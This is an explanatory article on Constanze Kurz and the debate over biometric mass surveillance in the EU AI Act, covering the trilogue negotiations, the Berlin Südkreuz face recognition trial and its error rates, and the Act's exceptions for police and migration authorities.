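# Constanze Kurz on the EU AI Act and biometric mass surveillance

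## Who is Constanze Kurz, and what was being negotiated?

Constanze Kurz is a German computer scientist, author and journalist, and a volunteer spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers. Much of her public work concerns state surveillance. Remote biometric identification, one form of such surveillance, was among the most disputed subjects in the negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689; in German, KI-Verordnung). Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. Campaigners who want it out of public spaces call it "biometric mass surveillance", a phrase the Act does not define, when it captures everyone in a place and not only suspects.

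### Kurz's work, and who speaks for whom

Kurz holds a doctorate from Humboldt University of Berlin. The dissertation, *Elektronische Wahlhelfer in der Demokratie* (2013), examined electronic voting aids in political elections. Kurz also advised the Federal Constitutional Court in several cases, including one on voting computers. The others, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's profile *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, concerned data retention, the anti-terror database, legal provisions on hacking, and the law governing the Federal Criminal Police Office. From 2010 to 2019 Kurz wrote a column, "Aus dem Maschinenraum" ("From the engine room"), in the arts pages of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

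During the first years of the column, Kurz also sat on a parliamentary commission on the internet and digital society. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, set it up in March 2010 with 17 members of parliament and 17 outside experts. The commission's final report was the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013). The Left Party had nominated Kurz, according to FIfF, an association of computer scientists on whose advisory board Kurz now sits. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Netzneutralität* lists Kurz as deputy chair of the working group on net neutrality. Markus Beckedahl, who founded netzpolitik.org in 2002, was also a member of that group.

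Kurz now works in the editorial department of netzpolitik.org, a German-language news site on digital rights, and has continued to speak about police surveillance. At the CCC's congress in December 2018, Kurz gave a talk on new police laws with Marie Bröckling and helped present the club's review of the year. The programme in pretalx's *Constanze Kurz* lists biometric video surveillance as the review's first topic. *Jetzt einsatzbereit* (Kurz, 2026), the abstract of a keynote for October 2026, describes a rather quiet round of digital armament among German police forces and intelligence services that includes remote biometric identification.

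The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), founded in 1981, says it has about 5,500 members, spread over 25 regional groups and a larger number of smaller, decentralised meet-ups. It also lists campaigns and lobbying among its activities, so it is a party to the dispute over surveillance as well as a source of technical expertise on it. Netzpolitik.org is in a similar position, since it does investigative reporting and asks readers for donations to defend fundamental rights.

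Because Kurz belongs to both the CCC and netzpolitik.org, readers can easily credit Kurz with sentences that other people wrote. Kurz's bylined texts and talks are evidence of what Kurz thinks. A CCC statement is evidence of the club's position, and Kurz may have drafted it or simply not objected. Joint letters are weaker evidence of Kurz's views. Seventeen organisations signed the open letter reproduced in Humanistische Union's *Menschenrechte schützen, biometrische Fernidentifizierung verbieten*, including the CCC, FIfF, the Catholic welfare association Caritas and a federation of legal aid groups for football fans. A text that so many groups can sign probably omits whatever one of them would dispute. An article by a netzpolitik.org colleague contains that colleague's reporting and judgement. No text by Kurz on the institutions' negotiating positions has come to light. The netzpolitik.org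 coverage of those positions quoted below is by Maximilian Henning, Alexander Fanta, Chris Köver and Serafin Dinges.

### How face recognition works

Face recognition software first finds a face in an image and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a template. Engineers train the network until photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software then compares templates instead of pictures. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two templates *a* and *b*, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

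The software reports a match whenever the score reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Lowering it makes the system confuse more strangers with one another, while raising it makes the system miss more of the people it is looking for, especially in bad light or when a face is half turned away.

When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the phone makes a one-to-one comparison to check whether this is the person who enrolled. *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts this use, which is voluntary and stays on the device, with comparing a face against existing databases such as police collections. Searching a crowd is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system compares every passer-by with every face on a watch list, and the chances of error add up.

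Some invented figures show how fast. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, which would be a very good rate for a phone. With 1,000 people on the watch list, each innocent passer-by faces 1,000 comparisons and so a chance of roughly one in 1,000 of setting off a false positive, an alarm in which the system wrongly matches a passer-by to a person on the list. At a station with 100,000 passers-by a day that makes about 100 false alarms daily. (The sum treats the comparisons as independent. Real faces are not quite that obliging, since relatives resemble each other.)

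The other distinction that mattered in Brussels was between real-time and retrospective identification. The law professor Peuker (2023) explains in *Kompetenzgrenzen der europäischen KI-Regulierung im Bereich der Gefahrenabwehr und Strafverfolgung* that the Commission's draft counted a system as "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification followed one another without significant delay, and as "remote" identification if the user did not know beforehand whether the person would be present. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post" identification, applies nearly the same matching later to recorded images or video. The difference matters to police because a live alarm lets officers stop someone on the spot, while a search of recordings can reach back as far as anyone has kept the footage.

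### From the Commission's draft to Parliament's ban

The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called the trilogue.

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. It would have prohibited real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions: searching for particular victims of crime or missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and pursuing suspects in offences that were covered by the European Arrest Warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each member state could decide whether to use the exceptions. The prohibition did not cover retrospective searches.

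Peuker called the exceptions tightly limited, but EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), an article by a European network of digital rights organisations, described them as a blueprint for the technology and complained that police could have put cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants. The plant example has some basis, because the arrest warrant's list of 32 offence groups includes trafficking in endangered plant species. The claim about cameras on every street is weaker, because the draft also required each use to be strictly necessary.

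Parliament showed its direction early, when it passed a resolution on AI in criminal law on 6 October 2021 that called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by law enforcement. The resolution had no legal force and was not part of the AI Act procedure. The two are confused in the introduction to *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a podcast by Fanta, Köver and Dinges, but Fanta explains the resolution's standing more exactly later in the episode. Some months before, Parliament had supported only a moratorium on face recognition in public, so Fanta took the vote as a sign that it was moving towards outright rejection.

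The governments moved in the opposite direction. According to EDRi, the Council's December 2022 position widened the Commission's exceptions and weakened the safeguards, but Austria and Germany openly disagreed with such broad use.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its own position by 499 votes. It removed the three exceptions and the limitation to law enforcement, which left a complete ban on real-time identification in public spaces by anyone. It also banned retrospective identification, except by police with judicial authorisation. It further banned using biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, scraping images to build face databases, and emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools.

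All this passed with a modest majority. The centre-right European People's Party failed in a last-minute attempt to remove or dilute the bans on public face recognition. EDRi reports that the separate votes on biometrics were decided by margins of 38 to 94 votes. A proposal to extend the bans to behavioural profiling of the kind France was planning for the 2024 Olympics lost by 27 votes. The bans therefore did not cover behaviour scanners (in German, *Verhaltensscanner*), video software that flags movements classed as suspicious without necessarily identifying anyone.

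A more basic objection was that the EU lacked the power to ban such surveillance, whether or not a ban was a good idea. Peuker developed this objection in a paper that grew out of an opinion for the German interior ministry. The Commission had based the prohibition on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the Union regulate data protection where authorities act within the scope of EU law. Peuker read this as an ancillary power that applies only where another article already gives the Union competence over the activity itself. The article on police cooperation covers cross-border work, so Peuker concluded that the Union could not impose the prohibition on purely domestic police operations. Other jurists read Article 16 more broadly and warn of chaos if domestic and cross-border data fell under different regimes. The legislators did not follow Peuker, and the final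 Act relies on Article 16 for its rules on police use of remote biometric identification.

### What the member states asked for

Trilogues leave few public traces, so a leak from this one is valuable. Just after the deal, Henning, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list"), published a document that the Council had tabled during the talks. Several passages are marked "draft agreement" or derive from the Commission, so not every line is a demand by governments alone.

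The Council kept the Commission's model for real-time identification, which was a prohibition with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, to avert threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to locate or identify people in connection with listed offences. A judicial authority would have to approve each use beforehand, but in urgent cases police could begin at once and apply for approval within 48 hours. If the authority refused, police would have to stop and delete the results.

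In one respect this was stricter than the 2021 draft. The offence had to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three, and the number of offence groups had fallen from 32 to 19. The list still included computer crime, sabotage and trafficking in cultural goods, along with murder and terrorism.

The governments' position was further from Parliament's on other points. The document lists retrospective identification as "High-risk use case only", meaning that the Act would permit it subject to duties such as documentation, human oversight and registration. Police would notify two supervisory authorities that they were using such a system, but the document does not include the court authorisation that Parliament wanted. Governments also asked to be allowed to categorise people biometrically by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation if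 the characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. They wanted the ban on emotion recognition to apply only in workplaces and education. Another clause, already marked as a draft agreement, covered the rule that two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities could be exempt where the rule was deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

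Citing reports by the news outlet Euractiv, Henning writes that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, seems to have supported the Council's demands for a time, while the other, Brando Benifei, resisted. Parliament's team eventually responded with its own list, which contained more prohibitions.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament gave up its complete ban on real-time identification and accepted exceptions for victims, terrorist threats and suspects in listed crimes, with limits on time and place. The European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes these as "narrow exceptions" subject to prior judicial authorisation. Retrospective identification was to be allowed only in a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Parliament prevailed on sorting people by sensitive characteristics, at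 least according to the first reports, and the Council prevailed on emotion recognition.

Officials spent the weeks after the political deal drafting the legal text. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of Parliament, then objected that the draft let police use retrospective face recognition without court approval, which Hahn said was not what the two sides had agreed in December. The trade publication Biometric Update reported the objection in *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

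Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, a statement for AlgorithmWatch published the same day, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) credited it with basic safeguards but criticised "glaring loopholes" and called on member states to close them. The Council approved the Act in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act does not itself authorise any police force to use real-time identification. Each government can leave the prohibition as it stands or pass a national law to allow the exceptions.

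## Why demand a full ban on biometric identification in public?

The CCC and its allies wanted the complete ban that Parliament gave up in the December 2023 deal, and they have published their reasons at length. But there is no known text from before the deal in which Kurz herself argues for a full ban. The closest is a 2018 interview in which someone else makes most of the arguments.

### Kurz's questions about Südkreuz

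*Seehofer soll die Ergebnisse des Tests am Südkreuz transparent machen* ("Seehofer should make the results of the Südkreuz test transparent"; Kurz, 2018) appeared on netzpolitik.org after the federal police had finished a year-long trial of face recognition at Berlin Südkreuz, a busy railway station. Horst Seehofer was interior minister at the time. Kurz wrote the introduction and the questions, but the judgements are those of the interviewee, Ulrich Schellenberg, then president of the German Bar Association.

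Kurz asked whether recruiting volunteers really freed the ministry from needing a legal basis, and whether cameras with built-in face recognition make any sense in the search for terrorists. Kurz also quoted an answer from summer 2017 in which the government said the trial's success did not depend on particular recognition rates. The ministry would call the trial a success if it found "significant added value" for the federal police. Kurz asked whether the measured rates should count in the decision, which is a fair question, since a trial with such a vague criterion can hardly fail. The previous minister, Thomas de Maizière, had already announced plans for nationwide biometric video surveillance while the trial was still running.

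Schellenberg worried less about the trial than about regular operation, when the people scanned would no longer be volunteers. Mass face matching would then be a massive interference with informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to decide how one's data is used, and Schellenberg said it had no legal basis. Schellenberg added that without proper deletion periods, nationwide use would amount to "optical data retention", comparable to the blanket storage of communications data that the European Court of Justice had rejected.

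### What the police measured

The trial ran from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018. The federal police connected three commercial systems, from Anyvision, Herta Security and OT-Morpho (now IDEMIA), to live video from the station's cameras. According to the government's answer in Deutscher Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018), 312 volunteers took part in the first phase and 201 in the second. The trial cost about €261,000, including about €12,000 in vouchers for participants and just under €1,000 in prizes.

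Volunteers carried transponders, which gave the police an independent record of who had walked past. For the first six months the systems compared passers-by with good photographs of the volunteers. The police then switched to stills from the station's ordinary surveillance cameras, because the pictures they have of real suspects are often poor. Staff checked the results on about seven days a month.

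The police published their report in October 2018. Left Party members of the Bundestag set out its main figures in questions to the government. Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018) contains the questions and the answers. The hit rate is the share of passing volunteers whom the software recognised. The false positive rate is the share of all passers-by whom it wrongly matched to someone on the list.

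| Phase and set-up | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, average of the single systems | 68.5% | not given |
| Phase 1, the three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Phase 2, alarm if any one system reports a match | over 80% | 0.34% |
| Phase 2, alarm only if the systems agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% |

The government also gave raw counts for the days staff checked. In the second phase there were 6,760 false positives among roughly 2,010,000 people, or 0.34%, which matches the table. The counts for the first phase, 4,397 among about 930,000, give 0.47%, not 0.67%. The government did not explain the difference.

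The CCC called the results unconvincing and deliberately prettified, and said that someone had "manipulated" them to make them look less disastrous. The members of parliament quote only this verdict from the CCC, but they also object to how the hit rate was calculated. The police put forward the rate for three systems working together, and a single system did clearly worse. Letting any of the three raise the alarm catches more wanted people, but it also produces the false alarms of all three. This is legitimate if the police intend to buy all three products, but the figure is misleading if they intend to buy only one. In November 2018 the government had no cost forecast for either option. "Manipulated" still seems too strong here, because the police report said openly that the combination would probably produce more false alarms.

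The ministry's public figures were more favorable. DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) reports them as an average of 80% accuracy and one false identification per 1,000 people. In the second phase, the combined system's false identification rate was more than three times as high, at about one in 300. Perhaps the ministry's figure covers only one system, not all three combined.

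Critics also objected to the trial's design. On the day it began, FIfF complained in *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017) that the police had promised prizes to the volunteers whom the cameras captured most often. The prizes gave volunteers a reason to look up, while a wanted person has a reason to wear a cap and look down at a phone. The government replied that when volunteers asked, it had told them to behave naturally, and that it expected the same rates in regular operation. It had not systematically measured the effect of hats and scarves. Another weakness was that in the second phase, the systems had to recognise people from pictures taken by cameras at the same station. The government saw no problem with this, arguing that other stations have similar equipment.

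The trial does not show whether the software makes more errors with some groups than with others. The same threshold applies to everyone, so if the software is worse at telling apart the faces of some group, members of that group will set off more false alarms. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German organisation that litigates for civil rights, says that face recognition has such discriminatory effects. When the members of parliament asked how the systems had treated people with darker skin, the government gave no error rates by group. It answered that the volunteers were meant to mirror the station's users and that the algorithms were trade secrets.

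All these figures are out of date. The Bundeskriminalamt, Germany's federal criminal police office, tested the technology on 200 commuters in 2006 and 2007 and found that it could pick wanted people out of a crowd only when conditions, above all the lighting, were right. The systems at Südkreuz already performed considerably better, and their rates were measured on products from 2017 and 2018, not those on sale in 2026.

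### How many alarms would be wrong?

If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and 10 of them are wanted, a system that recognizes 80% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else raises 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. An officer who responds to an alarm then has only about a 7% chance of facing the right person, because innocent people outnumber wanted people by almost 10,000 to one.

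If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of passers-by who are wanted, the share of alarms that are correct is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the same station has about one false alarm a day, and eight out of nine alarms are correct.

The Südkreuz false alarm rates lie above and below the one in this example. At 0.34%, the station would produce 340 false alarms a day. At 0.00018%, the rate when the systems had to agree on a match, it would produce one every five or six days and still find six or seven of the ten wanted people. So even in 2018 the police could have had very few false alarms if they were willing to miss a third of their targets. However, these rates come from a list of about 200 people. A longer list means more false alarms, and the police report mentioned a possible list of 600 Islamists whom the authorities considered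 potential attackers.

The government also argued that people wrongly matched would suffer no consequences, because the software would only raise alarms and an officer would compare the two pictures before anybody acted. That is plausible for a handful of alarms a day and less so for hundreds, but the police did not test this step, so the trial produced no evidence either way.

Anyone who opposes the technology only because of its mistakes will run out of objections as it improves. Error rates could still differ between groups after the average becomes good, but those differences can shrink too. The argument from anonymity does not depend on errors, because a system that recognises everyone correctly leaves nobody anonymous.

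### Anonymity, protest and infrastructure

A recording from an ordinary surveillance camera doesn't reveal much about a stranger's life until someone recognises them or works out who they are. Face recognition removes most of that work, and it can link recordings from many cameras to show where someone went and whom they met. People can avoid being tracked by their phones by leaving them at home, but they can't leave their faces behind. According to Eurozine's *The end of anonymity*, even an error-free system would mean "nothing less than the end of public anonymity".

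The CCC put the same argument to a Bundestag committee in June 2024, after the trilogue. In *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces* (2024), the club warned that such systems record every public appearance and make it possible to analyse each one in detail. Matthias Marx, not Kurz, represented the club at the hearing.

The loss of anonymity could also discourage protest, because people who expect the police to be able to name everyone in a crowd may stay away, even if they plan nothing illegal. In their Bundestag motion *Freiheit und Rechtsstaatlichkeit erhalten* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2020), the Greens said that democracies depend on public spaces that are basically free of surveillance, where people can move and speak freely. Benjamin Kees, a FIfF board member, said in 2017 that automated identification makes people uneasy about taking part in public life.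 Neither gave a count of people who had stayed at home, which would be difficult to produce, so the claim rests on how people can reasonably be expected to behave.

Police in Hamburg have already applied face recognition to a protest. After the riots at the 2017 G20 summit, they used the software Videmo 360 to look for people who had committed violent acts. DW reports that they searched surveillance footage along with private photos and videos, so the database also held the faces of people who had merely been there. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, saw no legal justification for storing the biometric data of innocent crowds in case the police later wanted to compare them with suspects. In October 2019 an administrative court nevertheless declared the order to delete the database unlawful. Kurz had noted in the introduction to the 2018 interview that the Hamburg police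 planned to keep using such software permanently.

Then there is the worry that equipment built for one purpose will serve others. AlgorithmWatch points out that many modern cameras already have face recognition built in, which means that an authority may only need to switch it on. Germany supplies several examples of purposes that grew:

- Until 2017 the law allowed automatic searches of passport photos only in criminal cases. According to DW, an amendment then allowed police and intelligence services to search them even without grounds for suspicion.
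- In June 2019, less than a year after the face recognition trial, a second project began at Südkreuz. It tested video software on unattended bags and on "streams or clusters of people".
- By January 2020 the interior ministry wanted automated face recognition at 135 stations and 14 airports, as FIfF reported in *Bündnis fordert Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (2020).

Yet Seehofer shelved the last plan after an alliance of civil society groups called for a ban. The ministry's stated reason was that too many questions remained open. Expansion is therefore not automatic, but plans for it tend to return. Police in Frankfurt have used live face recognition around the main station since summer 2025.

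### The Reclaim Your Face campaign

The demand for a ban became a European campaign while the AI Act was still being drafted. *Mehr und mehr biometrische Massenüberwachung in der EU* (Montag, Mcleod and colleagues, 2021) reports that in May 2020 EDRi published a position paper calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The Reclaim Your Face coalition, with the CCC as one of its lead organisations, took up the demand and launched a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that obliges the Commission to respond if a million people sign.

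The campaign also collected evidence. FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), FIfF's journal, asked readers to sign and described a plan to use requests for personal data to document where biometric surveillance was already happening.

Some of the campaign's successes were local. In November 2020 netzpolitik.org revealed that the city of Karlsruhe wanted to install a behaviour scanner in its centre, which the authorities advertised as compatible with data protection. The CCC's Karlsruhe chapter, Entropia, intervened, and the plan had been dropped by May 2021, according to the club's account in EDRi's *New win against biometric mass surveillance in Germany* (2021). The campaign used the term "biometric mass surveillance" broadly enough to cover the Karlsruhe system, which a ban on remote biometric identification alone would not have stopped.

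### What police and governments reply

Governments defend live face recognition for limited purposes, citing missing children, terrorist attacks and wanted offenders, and they point to the requirement of prior approval. Dieter Romann, head of the federal police, said after the Südkreuz trial that the technology would help officers recognise and arrest criminals without extra police checks. One contribution to about:intel's *Should we ban the use of automated video-surveillance?* would allow it only at known crime hotspots, under strict constitutional and operational standards.

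Terrorism is probably the hardest case for opponents of biometric identification. When police are looking for someone who has just carried out an attack, or is about to, a few hundred false alarms may be acceptable, and the German government said that a combined system with a higher error rate could be suitable in that situation. Schellenberg objected that cameras do not prevent attacks. Anis Amri, who drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, deliberately let a station camera film him making an Islamic State gesture. This answers the claim about prevention, but a live alarm could still be very useful for catching a fugitive.

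The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democratic group in the German parliament, regretted that the AI Act did not ban real-time identification. But it argued that the Act's fixed list of purposes ruled out blanket use and so prevented mass surveillance.

Campaigners reply that the cameras still measure everyone who passes, even though the list limits whom the police may look for. To find one missing child in a station, the software has to convert every passing face into a template, because any of them could be the child's. A judge can examine the reasons for the search and restrict it to certain hours and places, which reduces the number of people affected. But an abduction leaves no time to install anything, so the cameras, network and software have to be in place already, and they remain there between authorised searches. The Reclaim Your Face coalition therefore saw the December 2023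 deal as a step backwards, since it gave the EU its first conditions for using such systems and left most of the practices legal.

Campaigners sometimes add that the exceptions require databases covering everyone. This fits retrospective identification better than live searches. In Hamburg, for example, the police kept footage of a whole crowd. The claim is overstated for a live search, which needs only a watch list of the people the police are seeking.

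Much then depends on whether it matters that a machine measures a face and finds no match. The German government concluded that the Südkreuz trial had not interfered with fundamental rights much more than ordinary video surveillance does, because the systems had compared faces with a test database without establishing everyone's identity, and the police had deleted the data on time. If that is right, narrow exceptions with a judge's approval are a reasonable compromise. But only a ban will do if the measurement itself is the harm, or if one does not trust later governments to keep the exceptions narrow. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in their *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, called on behalf of AlgorithmWatch for a general prohibition that would bind private companies as well as the police.

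## What exceptions did police and migration authorities get?

The ban on live face recognition takes up two lines in Article 5 of the AI Act. The exceptions and conditions fill most of the next five pages of the text that the European Parliament and the Council settled in May 2024. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, wrote that the Act "only contains an in-principle prohibition". *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the same exceptions narrow. Kurz is not known to have objected to any single exception, so the critics below are other people.

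### Live identification by police

Article 5(1)(h) lets police use real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
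- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The terrorism clause is the loosest, because a threat can be foreseeable for years without ever being imminent. But Article 5(2) allows police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", so a general terror warning is not enough.

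Annex II lists 16 groups of offences, three fewer than the governments' negotiating document of 2023. It no longer includes computer crime or trafficking in cultural goods. Smuggling exotic plants, an example EDRi raised, could still be covered because the annex includes "environmental crime" and leaves its definition to national law.

Robbery is on the list only if it is "organised or armed". Suppose a man threatens a traveller with a knife on a station platform and takes a phone. A camera has filmed his face, but the police don't know his name, so they want the station's cameras to raise an alarm if he comes back. Because he used a knife, the offence is on the list. If he had acted alone and unarmed, the police could not search for him live.

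The police next need a national law that permits the live search. Under Article 5(5), a state can permit live identification for all of the purposes or only some, and it must specify which offences count. If the law permits the search, the police assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and send a reasoned request to a court or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. That body may agree only if it has objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and only for as long, in as many places and for as many people as strictly necessary. A request to search this one station on weekday evenings, because witnesses have seen the man there before, has a fair chance, but a request to search every station in the country should fail.

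If a witness calls to say that the man is on his way back to the platform, the police can switch the system on at once and apply to the court within 24 hours. The governments had wanted 48 hours. If the court refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. Deletion does not help a commuter whom officers have already stopped, but it keeps the police from accumulating data through urgent searches that no court would have approved.

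The police also may not take a decision with an "adverse legal effect" based solely on the software's output. This rules out an arrest based only on an alarm. It is less clear whether the rule covers a request to show identity papers, which is what most false positives would lead to.

The police must also notify two supervisory authorities of every use. Their annual reports to the Commission include how many requests the courts decided and with what result. The Commission publishes aggregated figures, so the public should be able to see whether judges ever refuse requests.

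### Could 6,000 warrants justify permanent scanning?

Patrick Breyer, who represented the German Pirate Party in the European Parliament until 2024, argued that the exceptions were broad enough to let the police justify scanning public spaces permanently. Some 6,000 people are wanted on European arrest warrants, he said, so the police always have someone to look for.

This goes too far as a reading of the Act. A warrant is not evidence that the wanted person is likely to walk through a particular station, and the court has to limit each search in time and place. According to recital 34, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the watch list must also be appropriate to the individual case. A list of everyone wanted in Europe would be hard to defend on that basis. Some of the warrants will also concern offences not listed in Annex II.

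The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so 6,000 wanted people are one in 75,000. If they travelled like everyone else, a station with 100,000 passers-by a day would see one or two of them daily. At the strictest Südkreuz setting, with a list of roughly 200 people, such a station would have one false alarm every five or six days. A list of 6,000 is 30 times as long. If false positives rise in proportion, the station would get about five a day, along with roughly one correct alarm. Police could handle that many, so false alarms alone would not prevent the use of such a system. The obstacle is the requirement of proportionality, since the cameras would measure 100,000 faces to find one person.

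A modified version of Breyer's point is stronger. The Act does not limit how long a search may last or how many people a watch list may include, and it does not forbid renewals. A large station could have one authorised search after another, each defensible and for a different suspect, and the cameras would hardly ever be off. Only the courts or a national law capping total use could prevent this.

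### Searching recordings

The police in the robbery case have a picture of the man, so they would probably start by comparing it with the photographs in their own files rather than using live cameras. The Act permits this retrospective identification as a high-risk use. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) compares the rules for real-time and retrospective identification.

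The rules are in Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full. Police need authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person. They do not need it for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that relate directly to the crime. Footage of the robbery is such a fact, so the police can use it to identify the person filmed without asking a court. If the software suggests a name and the police then want to trace that man through a week of recordings from other stations, they need authorisation, but they can start the search first and apply within 48 hours.

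| | Live cameras | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Offences covered | 16 groups, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | any criminal offence |
| Starting before approval | only in urgent cases; police apply within 24 hours | no urgency required; police apply within 48 hours |
| Who approves | a court or an independent administrative authority | a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
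| Exempt from approval | no category of search | first identification of a potential suspect |

When Parliament announced the deal in December 2023, it described retrospective searches as limited to serious crime, but Article 26(10) does not contain the word "serious". Police may therefore search recordings for an unarmed thief, even a shoplifter, whom they may not search for live, as long as the search is strictly necessary for the investigation.

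Svenja Hahn's objection to the missing court approval largely applies to the final text too. Investigators probably most often want this software to put a name to an unknown face, and that step needs no approval. A wrong match also does the most harm at that step, because it turns a stranger into a suspect. The argument for the exemption is that detectives have never needed a judge's permission to look through mugshots, and that a judge who saw footage of a robbery would nearly always approve the search. Police must still document each search in the case file, and they still may not take an adverse decision based on the software's output alone.

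Article 26(10) also forbids police to use these systems "in an untargeted way", without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. This prevents a force from running the software over every night's recordings to see who was about. It might not have prevented the Hamburg police from storing the faces of a whole crowd after the G20 riots, because that search did have a link to offences. Recital 95 is stricter and calls for searches that target particular people, places and times, in a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendment, explains that recitals do not bind on their own. Courts do use them to interpret the articles, however, so a case like Hamburg's could go either way.

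The boundary between the two regimes is uncertain. The Act rules out short delays as a way round the prohibition, but it does not specify how many minutes make a delay "significant". If the police search the platform's recording half an hour after the robber has returned, they have a strong incentive to call the search retrospective.

States can tighten both regimes because Articles 5(5) and 26(10) expressly allow it. The Act otherwise stops them from adding their own restrictions on AI systems. A government that finds the exemption for first identifications too generous can require a court order for every search.

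### Migration and borders

The Act mostly classifies migration authorities' AI systems as high-risk rather than prohibiting them. Annex III lists four kinds: polygraphs and similar tools, systems that assess the risk a traveller poses, software that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. Checking travel documents is exempt. The European Commission justifies the classification by saying that the people concerned are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. Providers and authorities then have to manage risks, keep logs and assign trained staff to oversee the system.

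The prohibition on live identification hardly applies to border control. It covers law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and recital 19 excludes border control areas from such spaces. An airport's departure hall is public but its passport control is not, and the Act leaves anything in between to be decided case by case. According to recital 38, an authority that scans a public place for purposes other than law enforcement needs no authorisation under the Act. But the General Data Protection Regulation still prohibits processing biometric data, with limited exceptions, and national data protection authorities have already used it to forbid some remote identification.

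Several safeguards are also weaker here than elsewhere:

- **The register.** Providers and public authorities must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can consult. Entries on biometric, police and migration systems go into a closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even these readers do not get everything, because the entries omit the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of its effects on fundamental rights. Secrecy makes sense for the details of an investigation. It is harder to justify for the bare fact that an asylum office uses a certain product.
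- **The second pair of eyes.** The final text kept the draft clause that lets police, migration, border and asylum authorities drop the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. At a small border post with one officer on duty the exemption is reasonable, but it is open to nearly all the authorities for which the rule would matter most. The staff must still be able to disregard the software's result.
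- **Emotion recognition.** The prohibition covers only workplaces and education. Recital 44 justifies it by the weak scientific basis of such systems, their limited reliability across cultures, and the imbalance of power between the parties. All of this applies at least as well to an asylum interview, and Parliament had wanted to include border authorities. In the Act's defence, Annex III covers such tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law, so it does not legalise any of them.

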